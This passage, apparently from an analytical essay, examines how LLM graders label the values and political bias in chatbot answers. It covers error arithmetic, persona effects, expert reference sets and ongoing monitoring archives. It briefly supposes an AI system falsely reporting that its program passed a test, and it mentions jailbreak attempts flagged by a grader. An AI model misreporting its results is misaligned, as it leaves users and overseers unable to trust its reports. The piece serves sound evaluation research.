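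Zhang and colleagues go further and conclude that language models have an "intrinsic value system". They asked each question in 625 invented situations, which varied in features such as economic pressure and social hierarchy. They modelled the values in an answer as a baseline plus two shifts, one caused by the situation and the other by step-by-step reasoning, and treated the baseline as the model's own disposition. But they measured the baseline from direct answers given with an empty system prompt. That is also a situation, and there is no obvious reason why a model's answers in it should reveal what the model would do in others.

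Their own follow-up gives another reason for doubt. They predicted whether a prompt would be enough to shift each of the ten values in Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, or whether the value was too firmly fixed. On a second data set, 14 of the 20 predictions were right. But a prompt was enough in 17 of the 20 cases, so always predicting that a prompt would be enough would have been more accurate. Five of the eight values that had seemed more firmly fixed shifted with a prompt alone.

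To infer a model's disposition from labels on its outputs, researchers would first need to show that the labelled value persists when the wording of the prompt and the user change. In the audit of six frontier models described earlier, however, presenting the user as a conservative Republican was enough to move the answers far to the right. Researchers should also remove any system prompt that asks for the value. Anthropic's scores for Claude with its usual instructions are a fair guide to what users of its chatbot will see, but not to how the model behaves in another company's product with different instructions.

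Conflicts are more informative than easy cases. According to Schwartz, trade-offs between competing values guide behaviour. A chatbot that helps with a charity appeal may only be reflecting its user's kindness, but one that refuses to help with a deception is acting against its user's wishes. Huang and colleagues classed 3.0% of Claude's responses as strong resistance to users' values, and found that Claude tended to state its own values more explicitly when resisting or redirecting them. These few conversations probably reveal more about Claude's dispositions than the many in which it was helpful.

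A system's actions can provide stronger evidence of its values than its statements. For example, a system that writes approvingly of honesty may or may not report that its own program failed a test when the user hasn't asked and a false report would look better. A grader could code both the statement and the action, but only the action shows whether the value affects what the system does when honesty puts it at a disadvantage.

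Researchers can also deliberately change a model's values and check whether the labels change to match. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) induces chosen values in models, then codes their outputs with a prompt almost identical to the one Huang and colleagues used in *Values in the Wild*. If the induced value appears more often and unrelated ones don't, the labels reflect a known difference between the models. If every value appears more often, the grader may just be reacting to more moralising language. Even the first result would only show a change in what the models write, so researchers would still need to test whether the models' actions changed.

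### What carries over from research on political texts?

The arithmetic of errors also applies to AI systems' answers, because it doesn't depend on what kind of text a coder reads. Suppose a company's chatbot gives biased answers 10% of the time and a rival's does so 4% of the time. A grader catches 60% of the biased answers from both. It wrongly flags 5% of the rival's unbiased answers but only 1% of the company's, because it is more familiar with their style. The measured rates are then 6.9% for the company and 7.2% for the rival, so the more biased chatbot appears slightly less biased.

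The tests of whether a coder follows its codebook also apply to graders of AI systems' answers. If a grader gives the same scores whether or not the rules penalise one-sided answers, it is applying its own standard of bias.

Accuracy figures for political texts don't carry over to chatbot answers. A model that codes manifestos well might still code these answers badly, because they are often hedged, respond to a user's wishes and may speak on the user's behalf. Huang and colleagues found that their grader too often recorded strong support for a user's values when the chatbot had only written persuasive text on request. Manifestos rarely pose that problem, since a party usually writes on its own behalf.

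Separate evidence would have to come from expert-labelled outputs, which are scarce. People reviewed only 80 conversations for Huang and colleagues, while ValuesML contains tens of thousands of sentences. A better reference set would be a random sample of real answers, with several experts labelling each answer before they see the grader's label. As with political texts, the experts should come from both the left and the right, and the researchers should keep each expert's individual labels.

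### Why use a model as the grader at all?

At three minutes each, one person would need about 15,000 hours to label the conversations that Huang and colleagues analysed. That person would also have to read hundreds of thousands of private conversations. In the study, no person had access to them. The models extracted the labels and left out private details, and the researchers worked with totals.

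A grader can also find rare cases that a small human-coded sample would probably miss. Huang and colleagues found possible jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, through labels such as "dominance" and "amorality" that mostly appeared in about 0.01% of conversations. They passed these cases on to Anthropic's safety teams. Many false alarms are acceptable for this purpose because people investigate the cases the grader finds. Published percentages need much more accurate labels because they don't get this check.

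Written instructions are easier to inspect than a person's judgement. Anthropic released its prompts, data and grading instructions, so a critic who disagrees with its idea of even-handedness can change the instructions and rerun the test. Huang and colleagues also printed their prompts in full. OpenAI described its five kinds of bias but published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, which makes its scores harder to check.

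In 2026 Anthropic let outside teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, study roughly 250,000 Claude conversations from April and May. The teams chose the research questions and controlled the codebook. But according to Anthropic's report on the project, Claude read the conversations and answered the questions, so the coder was still the developer's own model. Sending private conversations to a rival's model would be hard to justify, but Anthropic could run an open-weight model on its own computers as a second coder.

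Public questions don't have this obstacle. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* that one-off audits are not enough, because models change often and nobody can go back to see how they used to answer. They propose asking models questions on many topics daily or weekly and keeping the responses. Such an archive would also help when the grader changes. If this year's answers score as less biased than last year's, either the chatbot has improved or the new grader is more lenient. Regrading last year's answers with the new grader would show which explanation is right.
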